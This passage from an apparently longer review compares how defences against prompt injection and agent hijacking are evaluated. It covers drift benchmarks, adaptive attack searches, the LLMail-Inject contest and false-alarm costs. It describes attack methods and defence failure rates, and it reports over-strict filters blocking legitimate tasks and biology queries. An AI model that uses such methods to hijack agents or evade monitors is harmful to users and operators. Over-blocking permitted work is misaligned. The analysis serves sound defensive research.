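| GUARDIAN (static) | 26.2% | 44.5% | 58.3% |
| INFA-Guard (static) | 23.3% | 45.8% | 62.5% |
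| Simple updating | 22.5% | 29.8% | 40.5% |
| OpenEvoShield | 20.1% | 24.5% | 28.5% |

INFA-Guard seems to collapse, while attack success against OpenEvoShield rises by only 8.4 points. (The paper calls INFA-Guard the strongest static rival. On CSQA, GUARDIAN did better after round 30, but INFA-Guard stayed ahead of it on tool and memory attacks.) However, attack success also rose by 32 points with no defence at all, so the later attacks were more effective to begin with. A fairer measure is the share of successful attacks that each defence removes:

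$$\text{share removed} = 1 - \frac{\text{attack success with the defence}}{\text{attack success without it}}$$

| Defence | Rounds 1–30 | Rounds 31–70 | Rounds 71–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARDIAN (static) | 37% | 32% | 21% |
| INFA-Guard (static) | 44% | 30% | 15% |
| Simple updating | 46% | 54% | 45% |
| OpenEvoShield | 52% | 62% | 61% |

By this measure, OpenEvoShield didn't get worse, and the simple updating defence ended about where it began. In the last 30 rounds, OpenEvoShield removed a share of successful attacks 46 percentage points higher than INFA-Guard did, and simple updating accounts for 30 of those points. Most of the advantage therefore came from updating, not from handling the two kinds of drift separately. The three defences ranked in the same order on the other attacks. In the same 30 rounds, INFA-Guard removed 21% of successful tool attacks, simple updating 54% and OpenEvoShield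 81%. For memory attacks, the shares were 33%, 61% and 79%.

The figures for the first 30 rounds are less trustworthy. In the table, 55.6% of attacks succeeded against AgentSafe but only 41.5% succeeded with no defence, probably because the two numbers come from different experiments. Zhang and colleagues also report a separate, single-phase comparison, and say they took its results for five static defences from Zhou and colleagues. The same five numbers appear, to the decimal, in the figures for the first 30 rounds. Zhou and colleagues ran their agents on GPT-4o-mini, where 59.3% of attacks succeeded without a defence, whereas Zhang and colleagues say that all their experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash-Lite.

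Measured against 59.3%, AgentSafe removes 6% of successful attacks and INFA-Guard removes 61%, not 44%. Attack success can also depend heavily on the model. Zhou and colleagues tested Inspector, a defence that adds an agent to review messages, and found an attack success rate of 26.9% on GPT-4o-mini and 76.3% on a large Qwen model. Some of INFA-Guard's apparent decline after round 30 could therefore come from a change of model. Comparisons within the later phases don't have this problem if all the defences ran on the same model there.

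### Attacks that were meant to be unseen

The defences differed most in how well they detected the four new categories of attack in the last 30 rounds. OpenEvoShield detected 61.8% of these attacks, the simple updating defence 19.3% and INFA-Guard 3.1%. No static defence detected more than 7.2%.

To count as unseen, an attack had to differ from all earlier ones in two ways: in how it worked, and in the wording or meaning of its trigger. Zhang and colleagues then removed exact duplicates and checked that each attack was at least a set distance from every training example in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The four categories were:

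- **New trigger phrases.** A language model paraphrased known injections so that they shared no words with the old triggers, and people checked that they still expressed an attack.
- **Undocumented features of tools.** The attacker uses parameters that don't appear in the tool's description.
- **Flooding.** The attacker fills the shared memory with misleading text.
- **Attacks from another domain.** These were written for teams of coding agents and adapted to other tasks.

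At least two of these categories don't seem to have been new. In the paper's examples, an attacker exploits a hidden feature of a tool in round 45, and an attacker floods the memory in round 55. The standard instructions for tool and memory attackers also describe these methods. OpenEvoShield could therefore have trained on both before round 71, while the static defences could not. OpenEvoShield's best result among the four categories, 71.5%, was on flooding. It is also doubtful that the new trigger phrases count as a new category. A paraphrase changes an attack's wording but not how it works, so by the paper's own rule it is a variant of a known attack.

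The attacks from another domain are probably the cleanest test. OpenEvoShield detected 52.2% of them, its lowest result but still far above the static defences' averages.

The measure of how well each system detects unseen attacks may also favour OpenEvoShield. When Zhang and colleagues removed the "unknown" label, OpenEvoShield's detection of these attacks fell to 0.0%, yet attack success rose only from 15.8% to 22.5%. It must still have stopped many of the new attacks, so its detection figure seems to count only those it labelled "unknown". Its rivals have no such label but score above zero, which suggests that their detections were counted differently, so attack success is the safer basis for comparison.

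### False alarms and the two learning rates

A test in which attacks and normal behaviour both change should be most useful for measuring false alarms. OpenEvoShield wrongly flagged 3.5% of normal agents in rounds 1–30, 4.2% in rounds 31–70 and 4.8% in rounds 71–100. GUARDIAN's rate rose from 6.4% in the first of these phases to 9.2% in the last.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of OpenEvoShield one at a time. These are the results for the last 30 rounds:

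| Version | Attack success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 15.8% | 4.8% |
| Same learning rate for both sides | 22.7% | 8.5% |
| No updating of attack detectors | 35.2% | 10.2% |
| No updating of normal behaviour | 25.1% | 14.5% |
| No "unknown" label | 22.5% | 3.5% |

The middle rows are the paper's best evidence for testing both sides together. False alarms more than doubled without updates to the attack detectors, and more attacks succeeded without updates to the model of normal behaviour. Each kind of update affected both kinds of error, as one would expect from the argument for two-sided tests. Removing the "unknown" label, by contrast, let more attacks succeed but reduced false alarms, since some of what looked unknown was legitimate.

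The ratio between the two learning rates also mattered. On CSQA in rounds 31–70, the defence succeeded on 87.5% of tasks when attack detectors learned ten times as fast as the model of normal behaviour, compared with 82.5% when they learned twice as fast and 81.3% when they learned fifty times as fast.

In a worked example of the conflict, a team gets two new tools in round 55, just as an attacker starts to flood the team's memory. The simple updating defence treats both changes as the same drift. It misses the attack, and its false alarm rate rises to 18.3%. OpenEvoShield's false alarm rate peaks at 4.1%, and it learns to detect the attack by round 58.

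The printed settings don't fit this account, however. OpenEvoShield represents normal behaviour as a region around a centre, $\mu$, and after each round moves the centre towards the latest observation, $z$:

$$\mu^{(t)} = (1-\alpha)\,\mu^{(t-1)} + \alpha\, z^{(t)}$$

The stated slow rate is $\alpha = 0.0001$. If normal behaviour moved to a new place and stayed there, the centre would cover only $1 - 0.9999^{100}$, or about 1%, of the distance in 100 rounds. At this rate, the invented monitor described earlier would keep flagging a legitimate change for more than 4,000 rounds. In the worked example, the rate briefly rises to 0.00038, but the centre still covers only about 0.1% of the distance by the time the boundary has supposedly adapted.

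OpenEvoShield may make many more updates in each round than in the published algorithm, or the low false alarm rate may come from another component, a small language model that scores how normal an agent's messages look. The scorer and the moving boundary are in the same module, so removing the module doesn't show which of them kept false alarms down.

The settings for the "unknown" label contain another contradiction. Training is supposed to push an "energy" score below a margin $m_{\text{in}}$ for familiar cases and above a higher margin $m_{\text{out}}$ for unfamiliar ones. The paper prints $m_{\text{in}} = 25$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -25$, which is the wrong way round. With those values, training would not penalise any score between −25 and 25, so it would do nothing to separate the two kinds of case in that range, which includes the threshold for "unknown", −15. This may be a misprint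 that swapped the two numbers, but another team would have to guess to reproduce the detector from the paper.

### Conditions that favoured the updating defences

OpenEvoShield's attack detectors learn from the correct labels after every round. A company would have to investigate each case to get such labels, and it would never get them for attacks that nobody noticed. The test shows how well the system adapts when it promptly receives correct labels, including for the attacks it missed. A detector that trained on its own labels could do much worse.

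The static defences could not retrain, though their operators would presumably retrain them at some stage in 100 rounds. Only one rival updates, and it has neither separate learning rates nor an "unknown" label. It would be useful to know how GUARDIAN, which did better than INFA-Guard on CSQA after round 30, would have done with the same retraining.

The drift is scripted in three phases, and Zhang and colleagues concede that real drift may be less regular. The attacking agents respond to objections from other agents, but they don't know about the detector or try to evade it. OpenEvoShield reportedly recovers from each new variant within five to eight rounds, but the next variant arrives after five. If recovery often took longer than five rounds, losses should have built up, yet the paper reports only a short dip each time.

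These dips are also small enough to be noise, since each new variant lowers the defence's success rate by only 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points. The paper doesn't state how many cases a round contains. With 100 cases and a success rate of 88%, one standard error would be about 3 points, which is larger than the dips. Measuring them reliably would take thousands of cases per round.

The paper gives no error bars for its main results, and it isn't clear how many runs they come from. An appended checklist mentions single runs, but it describes a different system, from *PropGuard* (2026). Two tables also disagree about OpenEvoShield on CSQA in the first phase. Both give an attack success rate of 20.1%, but one puts the defence's success rate at 79.9% and the other at 91.2%. Differences of a few points between defences therefore mean little. The gap between static and updating defences in the last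 phase is much larger, and appears for all three kinds of attack.

### Two-sided tests in network security

The best alternative protocol comes from network intrusion detection. *ACORN-IDS* (Fuhrman, Gungor and Rosing, 2026) tests its detector twice, first with only the attacks changing and then with normal traffic changing too. It divides each of five public datasets into four or five stages, with different types of attack in each stage. In the second version of the test, it also groups normal traffic into clusters of similar records and assigns one cluster to each stage.

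Their detector gets no attack labels. It learns from a small set of traffic known to be normal and a larger unlabelled stream that contains attacks. After each stage, they test it on the data from every stage and record the results in a table of scores $R_{ij}$. Here $i$ is the last stage it has trained on and $j$ is the stage under test. Scores with $j < i$ show whether it has forgotten old attacks, and scores with $j > i$ show how well it detects attacks it has not yet seen. They report averages over three runs.

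When only the attacks changed, the detector's average F1 score after the last stage was 43.5% higher than that of the best rival that learns only from normal traffic. When normal traffic changed too, its lead over the best rival shrank to 18.5%. But the rivals trained once in the first test, while in the second they retrained after each stage, using the same kind of memory of old normal traffic as the detector. The smaller lead could come from the retraining, the drift in normal traffic, or both.

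In the two-sided test, the new detector had no lead on future stages. Its F1 score averaged 57.2%, compared with 58.7% for SLAD, a retrained rival. OpenEvoShield's advantage over static defences might shrink in the same way if those defences could also be retrained.

The clusters are a rough substitute for real drift because they produce sudden changes that don't follow the dates of the traffic. The way a tester arranges the data can also decide whether normal behaviour appears to change at all. Fuhrman and colleagues presented the normal traffic in the CICIDS2017 dataset cluster by cluster and found that detectors trained only once got steadily worse. *IDSForge* (2026) presents the same dataset day by day and concludes that normal traffic to a server is largely stable. Its detector had an F1 score of 97.55% after training only on Monday's harmless traffic. The dataset covers only five days,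 which is too short to show how traffic changes over months, so neither result establishes how much normal traffic drifts in practice.

According to *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), most earlier work on intrusion detectors that keep learning presents harmless traffic only in the first stage. That paper includes it in every stage, because a real network always carries harmless traffic. This lets a tester check whether learning a new attack makes the detector forget what normal traffic looks like, but not whether the detector can cope when normal traffic changes.

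### What a stronger test would need

The 100-round protocol improves on a one-sided test by recording missed attacks and false alarms together while a defence learns. To show that the two kinds of drift really interact, though, a tester would have to run the same defence under four conditions: no drift, new attacks only, new normal behaviour only, and both. For the false alarm rate $F$, the interaction is

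$$I = F_{\text{both}} - F_{\text{attacks only}} - F_{\text{normal only}} + F_{\text{neither}}$$

Suppose the false alarm rate is 3% without drift, 4% with new attacks and 6% with new normal behaviour. If the effects simply added, the rate with both changes would be 7%. If the measured rate were 12%, the interaction would be 5 points, and separate tests would have missed it. If the interaction were close to zero, the simpler tests would be enough. Zhang and colleagues tested with no drift and with both changes, and Fuhrman and colleagues tested with new attacks only and with both changes, so neither team can calculate the interaction.

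The tester should release some labels late and withhold others entirely. It could release the correct label for a flagged case after several rounds, as if an analyst had reviewed it, and release labels for missed attacks only when the damage would have become visible. Every competing defence should be able to retrain on the same labels at the same times, so that any remaining advantage comes from its design rather than its access to information.

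Drift in normal behaviour should be irregular and come from recognisable events. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulates a new service, a reorganisation and a holiday in a company's logs, and repeats the test with ten random seeds. One detector's false alarms rose from 30 to 35 a day, while those of simple statistical baselines rose from 317 to 393. A many-round test could combine events like these with new attacks, at different times in each run. Repeating the test would be practical, because one 100-round run of OpenEvoShield takes about 18 hours on four graphics processors, so five runs would take less than four days.

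The tester should also save each version of the defence, along with the attacks and normal cases from each round. For jailbreaks, *DARWIN* (2026) saves an attacking system and a guard at seven stages of their development and runs every saved attacker against every saved guard. This separates improvements in the attacks from improvements in the defence. Running every saved guard on the normal cases from every round would do the same for false alarms.

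The score should also count harmless tasks. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) trained a guardrail for agents by updating it and an attacker in turn. It scored each version of the guardrail on harmless tasks as well as attacks, because a guardrail judged only on attacks would score best by rejecting everything. However, it didn't add new kinds of harmless task as the attacks developed, so it doesn't test how well the guardrail handles changes in normal behaviour.

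Some attacks should coincide with legitimate changes, as in the worked example with the new tools. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) notes that an attacker may inject malicious drift while genuine drift is under way. A script can include a few such coincidences, but an attacker watching the deployment could wait until the detector was least able to tell an attack from a legitimate change.

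## The case for testing against attackers who adapt

An attacker who watches a defence and chooses when and how to attack looks for its weakest point and, having found it, can use it repeatedly. Because these attacks aren't random draws from a distribution, proponents of adaptive testing conclude that a defence's average performance, even over a realistic simulation of drift, is a poor guide to how it will hold up against someone trying to beat it.

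### Average and worst case

Let $A$ be the set of permitted attacks and $\ell(d,a)$ the loss when attack $a$ meets defence $d$, for example the probability that the attack succeeds. Fixed benchmarks, held-out datasets and tests with drift all estimate an expected loss. An adaptive test aims at the maximum:

$$L_{\text{avg}}^{(t)}(d) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim P_{\text{att}}^{(t)}}[\ell(d,a)], \qquad L_{\max}(d) = \max_{a \in A} \ell(d,a)$$

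A filter's average loss can't exceed its maximum loss under any distribution of attacks, even one that drifts, but the average can be far below the maximum. Suppose that 1,000 attacks are equally common. One filter always stops 999 of them and never stops the last. Another lets each attack through 5% of the time. The first filter has an average loss of 0.1% and a maximum of 100%, while the second has 5% for both. A tester who samples attacks will much prefer the first filter, but an attacker who knows its weak point can get through every time. An attacker who can keep retrying will eventually get past the second filter too, but only after failures that the operator may notice. A chronological test would show the first filter's weakness only after attackers had found it and begun to use it.

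Nobody can try every attack in $A$, so testers search for ones that work. Like a fixed benchmark, a search gives only a lower bound on the worst case. But unlike a benchmark, which uses the same attacks on every defence, a search lets the tester learn from each failure and adapt the attacks to the defence. *AutoPI* (2026) describes a score on a fixed set as robustness to a "frozen distribution", which an adaptive attacker has no reason to stay within. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concluded from its agent-hijacking experiments that even when a new system resists the known attacks, people who try to break it can find other weaknesses.

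The argument for testing against attackers who adapt comes from computer security, where testers assume that the attacker knows how the system works. It entered machine learning through work on image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tailored attacks to nine defences from a single conference, breaking six completely and a seventh partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves.

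### Twelve defences for language models

According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), research on language models largely went back to testing defences against fixed attacks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose twelve published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. They attacked each with the automated method they thought most likely to work, and also ran a contest in which people attacked some of the defences.

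For seven of the defences, they used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo and compared the benchmark's standard attack with an automated search that could make up to 800 attempts per scenario. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are detectors. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. These are the attack success rates with two underlying models:

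| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, standard attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
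| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The other five did no better. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, which the search raised to 96%. Attacks on RPO, a protective prompt against jailbreaks, succeeded 96% to 98% of the time. Attacks succeeded every time against two more defences that rely on training, Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Data Sentinel, a detector that missed almost no attacks in its original paper, let attackers redirect the model to a task of their choice, which the model then did with over 80% accuracy.

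The GPT-5 Mini columns are the best evidence for adaptive testing. Every row is zero with the standard attack, so a developer would have learned nothing about the defences or whether the model needed one. But the adaptive search found that the undefended model was vulnerable in three quarters of the scenarios.

It also found differences between defences. Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a drop too large to be chance on 80 scenarios. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness, which fits their results on Gemini but not the GPT-5 Mini result.

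The two kinds of test differ in the number of attempts as well as in adaptation. The standard attack gets one template, while the search counts a scenario as broken if any of up to 800 attempts works. Some of the rise in successful attacks must therefore come from the extra attempts and some from adaptation. Running several hundred different known attacks on each scenario would separate the two effects. On Gemini, the standard attack also got past five of the seven defences in 15% to 28% of cases, so those defences already looked weak without adaptation.

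Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because most of the selected attacks would have been bound to fail against them. Their results therefore apply to detectors, prompts and training, and don't show that every defence fails against an adaptive attacker.

### Why the worst case is harder to define for language models

The maximum is meaningful only if the tester can say what belongs to $A$. For images, researchers usually allowed only a small change to each pixel, as in RobustBench. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that this limit was artificial but allowed fair comparisons. An attacker on a language model can enter any text, and researchers usually set no limit. Some inputs then count as attacks only in a trivial sense. For example, asking a model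 to repeat a harmful passage will produce harmful text, but the attacker already has that text.

The loss is also harder to define. A classifier either mislabels an image or doesn't, but people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Testers usually use another language model to judge the answers, and an attack may fool this judge as well as the defence. Automated search makes the problem worse because it selects for anything that raises the score, including answers the judge wrongly counts as successes. Nasr and colleagues found such cases and checked the successful attacks by hand.

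Automated search for attacks works less well on text than on images. Algorithms that needed little computation found better image attacks than people did, but Rando and colleagues note that people still outperformed algorithms at attacking language models, so the measured worst case depended on whom the tester could recruit. They also report a more optimistic view, that jailbreaks may be a conceptually simpler problem than altered images, because a defence only has to prevent certain behaviour in every context, while a classifier has to label every image correctly.

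The worst case also depends on the resources the attacker is assumed to have. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit, arguing that a defence isn't secure in any strong sense if a day of computing on a GPU cluster can break it. That standard is reasonable for a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, but a shop that wants to stop customers from misusing its chatbot may care more about what an attacker can do in an afternoon.

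### LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest open record of people adapting to defences. In its public contest, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to hijack a simulated email assistant. To succeed, an email had to reach the assistant, get past the defence and make the assistant send an unauthorised message with the right recipient and content.

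The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025. It had 40 sub-levels, each with its own combination of defence, language model and set of emails. The defences were a commercial text classifier from Microsoft, an activation probe called TaskTracker, a language model acting as a judge, Spotlighting, and all four together.

Fewer than 1% of the submissions in this phase succeeded, but teams could learn from their failures, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also calculated the share of teams that eventually beat each sub-level they tried. The second column below gives this share for the level in which attackers had to steal a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The third is an average over the first phase's four levels, counting only teams that succeeded. The last shows how many of the first phase's attacks each detector caught when the organisers replayed them, including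 attacks written against other defences.

| Defence | Teams that beat it | Average failures before first success | Attacks caught on replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% |
| Language model judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% |

The judge's row shows the difference between average and worst case on real attacks. The judge caught 99.4% of the recorded attacks, yet nearly a third of the teams that worked on it got through. It did make them work much harder, but the average of 506 is a rough guide because the standard deviation was almost twice as large. Only 16.6% of teams beat all the defences together.

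Emails that evaded the detectors were also less effective as attacks. The assistant tried to send a message in response to about 19% of the emails that the detectors flagged, but only 4% of those they did not flag. Text that looks harmless enough to pass is often too mild to hijack the assistant. Of the emails that triggered exactly the message the attacker wanted, the detectors stopped about 88%.

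The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase in March and April 2025. This time nobody beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers can't tell which change helped, because they had changed nearly everything at once, including the classifier, the judge's instructions and the system prompt, and had added a filter for close copies of earlier attacks. Attackers also made fewer submissions, averaging about 3,800 per sub-level compared with 9,300 in the first phase. Their attacks seem to have been harder to detect, at least by their wording, because the original text classifier caught only 42.5% of them.

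*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), a study of 14 models, presents an adaptive method that changes one variable at a time, which would make results easier to interpret.

The recorded attacks remain useful as a fixed test. Replayed unchanged, they succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5. Meta SecAlign is the most instructive case because it has undergone all three kinds of test. Its attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo's standard attacks, 32% on attacks that people had adapted to other systems, and 96% when Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks against it specifically. The tasks differ, so the exact gaps mean little, but the rate rose as the attacks became more adaptive, as proponents of adaptive testing would expect.

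### What an adaptive test must declare

A success rate from an adaptive test describes the attacker as well as the defence. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), disagreements about how well a defence works are often disagreements about what the attacker can do. A tester should therefore state what the attackers knew, what they learned after each attempt, how many attempts they had, and how much effort they made. The three tests above differ on all of these:

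| | Search by Nasr and colleagues | Contest by Nasr and colleagues | LLMail-Inject, first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Varied; for MELON, tests with and without knowledge of the defence | Participants didn't know whether a defence was present | How each defence worked, but not the system prompt or exact tool names |
| Feedback | The agent's behaviour and a score, plus the detector's own score and verdict | The agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the result | Which steps had worked, but not the assistant's answer |
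| Attempts | Up to 800 per scenario | Repeated submissions | Repeated submissions, with no penalty for failure |
| Effort | One run per scenario | More than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes | 621 participants over eight weeks, with cash prizes |

An attacker's knowledge of the defence can change the result. Against MELON on a Llama model, the attack search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it. The number of attempts matters as much. On GPT-5 Mini with no defence, the median successful search needed 58 attempts, so a test that stopped at 50 would have missed at least half of the successes. *AutoPI* therefore reports the success rate as a function of the number of attempts, so that readers with different attackers in mind can use the same test.

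Effort is the hardest to state because a count of attacks can mislead. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* that a higher count may be the same attack repeated. Abdelnabi and colleagues checked for this by grouping their 208,095 distinct prompts into 500 clusters by wording. The twenty largest clusters held between 1,000 and 3,000 prompts each, so no single approach dominated.

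Results can also depend on which models the attacker was trained against. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan tested a new model on 85 recorded agent tasks using Shade, an automated attacker it had trained against Claude models. A lower success rate against a non-Claude model could therefore mean that the model is more robust, or that Shade has had less training against it, and the report advises caution in comparing models.

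Developers also describe such tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, states that the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, and that the model did about as well as its predecessor or better on every prompt-injection test reported. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published three weeks earlier, also reports no critical-severity jailbreak. How reassuring these findings are depends on who looked for jailbreaks, for how long and with what access. For both models, Anthropic also set its safeguards with a wider safety margin, accepting that they would block some harmless requests while it worked to reduce false alarms.

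### Objections to adaptive testing

Critics reply that a failed search proves nothing. Nasr and colleagues agree that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and their results show how misleading a failed search can be. In the 29 scenarios used in both the search and the contest, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario, including the nine or so where the search had failed. The comparison favours the people, since many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once, but an operator who had relied on the search would have wrongly trusted the defence in those nine or so scenarios.

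Failed attacks are stronger evidence for a defence when the attackers have tried harder. The two-stage filter in *Constitutional Classifiers++* withstood more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it. That is much better evidence than resistance to a handful of old templates, though further attempts might still succeed. A successful attack is more conclusive because it shows that the defence has a weakness.

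The evidence also supports the complaint that results depend on the searcher's skill. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them beat 75%, and the other two did worse than the automated search. Success rates per submission are even less reliable. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of the contest's submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard detector and 23.8% with it. This is probably because different people attacked the two versions, or had learned more by the time they reached the second, rather than because the detector made the agent easier to hijack. This is a good reason to test competing defences against the same attackers under the same limits, and to distrust rankings pieced together from separate tests.

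A more practical objection is that many real attackers don't adapt. They copy prompts from the internet, and a defence that stops known attacks will stop most of them. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against such attackers. Old emails from LLMail-Inject also worked on newer models, which shows that reused attacks are a real threat, and a fixed test can measure that threat with little effort.

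But somebody had to write those emails, and once one person has found a weak point, others can copy the attack without repeating the search. Piet and colleagues took most of their jailbreaks from a website that existed for sharing them. The objection is strongest when each success does little harm and the operator can respond before an attack spreads, and it is weak when a single success could do great harm. In another contest, run by Gray Swan with government institutes and leading laboratories, participants had to hijack an agent and hide this from its user. *Your AI agent can be compromised, you'd never know* reports more than 272,000 attempts, with successes against every model, so an operator can't count on noticing the first attack.

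The last complaint, that adaptive tests rarely measure false alarms, is only partly fair to these two studies, because Nasr and colleagues measured how many ordinary tasks each agent completed. PIGuard resisted the search better than any other defence on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. Some of PIGuard's apparent robustness comes from blocking legitimate work. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep this advantage if it were tuned to a tolerable false alarm rate.

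Abdelnabi and colleagues kept each classifier's false alarm rate below 5% on a test set and 300 synthetic emails. For the replays they used stricter thresholds, which produced no false alarms on the synthetic emails. With only 300 emails, the true rate for similar emails could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Real inboxes also contain many more kinds of instruction than the synthetic set. In both studies the attackers kept changing their methods while the legitimate tasks stayed the same.

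## How much changes in normal behaviour matter

Most tests of AI defences vary the attacks but not the harmless cases. It is reasonable to focus on attacks because filters exist to stop them, and a missed attack may go unnoticed, whereas users complain about false alarms and the operator can then address them. The argument for varying the harmless cases too is that nearly all traffic is harmless, so even a small rise in the false alarm rate produces many false alarms. Operators often respond by loosening the defence or switching it off, and it then misses attacks it used to catch.

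### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose a filter reads a million requests, 100 of which are attacks. It starts with a detection rate of 99.7% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, like the self-labelling jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues tested. Attack drift might cut the detection rate to 95.8%, the rate their detector had without retraining. Normal drift might raise the false alarm rate to 1%.

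| | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 99.7 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| Attack drift | 95.8 | 4.2 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| Normal drift | 99.7 | 0.3 | 10,000 | 1.0% |

Attack drift costs the operator four more missed attacks, and normal drift costs 9,000 more false alarms. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are attacks, $\Delta D$ the fall in the detection rate and $\Delta F$ the rise in the false alarm rate. The two kinds of drift do equal harm when

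$$\frac{\text{cost of a missed attack}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,\Delta F}{\pi\,\Delta D} = \frac{0.9999 \times 0.009}{0.0001 \times 0.039} \approx 2{,}300$$

The four missed attacks therefore matter more only if each does over 2,300 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is plausible for a filter that blocks help with nerve agents, but hard to believe for a shop's chatbot, where a typical jailbreak produces an embarrassing screenshot. The break-even figure also depends on how common attacks are and what share of them the filter detects. It would fall to about 23 if one request in 100 were an attack, or to about 100 if a new kind of attack cut detection to 12%, as the suffix attack GCG did to Piet and colleagues' detector.

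To choose thresholds for their Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues gave the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and the share of attacks missed a weight of 5. Although the first weight is ten times the second, a missed attack counts for more than a false alarm, because the weights apply to rates and harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the weights imply that a missed attack is as bad as about 1,000 false alarms. With these weights, the normal drift in the example does 2.3 times as much damage as the attack drift.

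Anthropic gave much more weight to avoiding missed attacks in biology. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model, because misuse could be catastrophic. Within weeks, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology queries passed on by about 85%. The company checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests.

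The rarity of attacks also affects how useful a published result is. *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for rogue agents, reports that a language model judge caught 95.4% of rogue behaviour and wrongly flagged 5.6% of normal behaviour. In the test, 8.1% of cases were rogue, which the paper calls a realistic base rate, so about 60% of the judge's alarms were real. If one case in 10,000 were rogue, only about one alarm in 590 would be real at the same error rates.

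### How false alarms turn into missed attacks

The break-even calculation counts each false alarm as a nuisance of fixed size. But if people have to act on the alarms, too many false ones can also cause them to miss attacks. The share of attacks stopped is then the detection rate times the share of real alarms that reviewers handle correctly. If that second share falls from 95% to 85% when the number of alarms rises from 1,000 to 10,000, ten more attacks get through, which is more than twice the loss from attack drift.

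Data on permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggest how far users' attention can fall. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

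Claude Code asked about many routine actions, so its prompts resemble the output of a detector with an extremely high false alarm rate. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had less reason to be careful than with their own code. Anthropic was also arguing for a replacement, an automatic classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline within sessions is what one would expect if repeated harmless prompts made people stop reading.

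Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic's own figures for the classifier, a 0.4% false alarm rate on real traffic and a 17% miss rate on overeager actions. If each action independently has a 0.4% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 4% in a session of ten actions and 33% in a session of 100. Users who give agents longer tasks will therefore see more interruptions per task even if the false alarm rate stays the same.

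### PIDS-Bench

The tenfold rise in the example was invented. *PIDS-Bench*, by Shire and Kim, measures how high false alarms can go when harmless prompts resemble attacks or arrive in a new format. Besides an ordinary test set of 3,918 prompts, it has four main stress tests:

- **Over-defence:** 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system prompts. Of these, 872 come from public collections, and the other 600 were written to resemble injections.
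- **Obfuscation:** 405 injections disguised with digits for letters, look-alike characters or invisible characters.
- **New subjects:** 2,000 prompts about medicine, law, finance and code, half of them injections.
- **New structure:** 1,998 prompts made with the three changes of format described earlier, such as wrapping a prompt in JSON.

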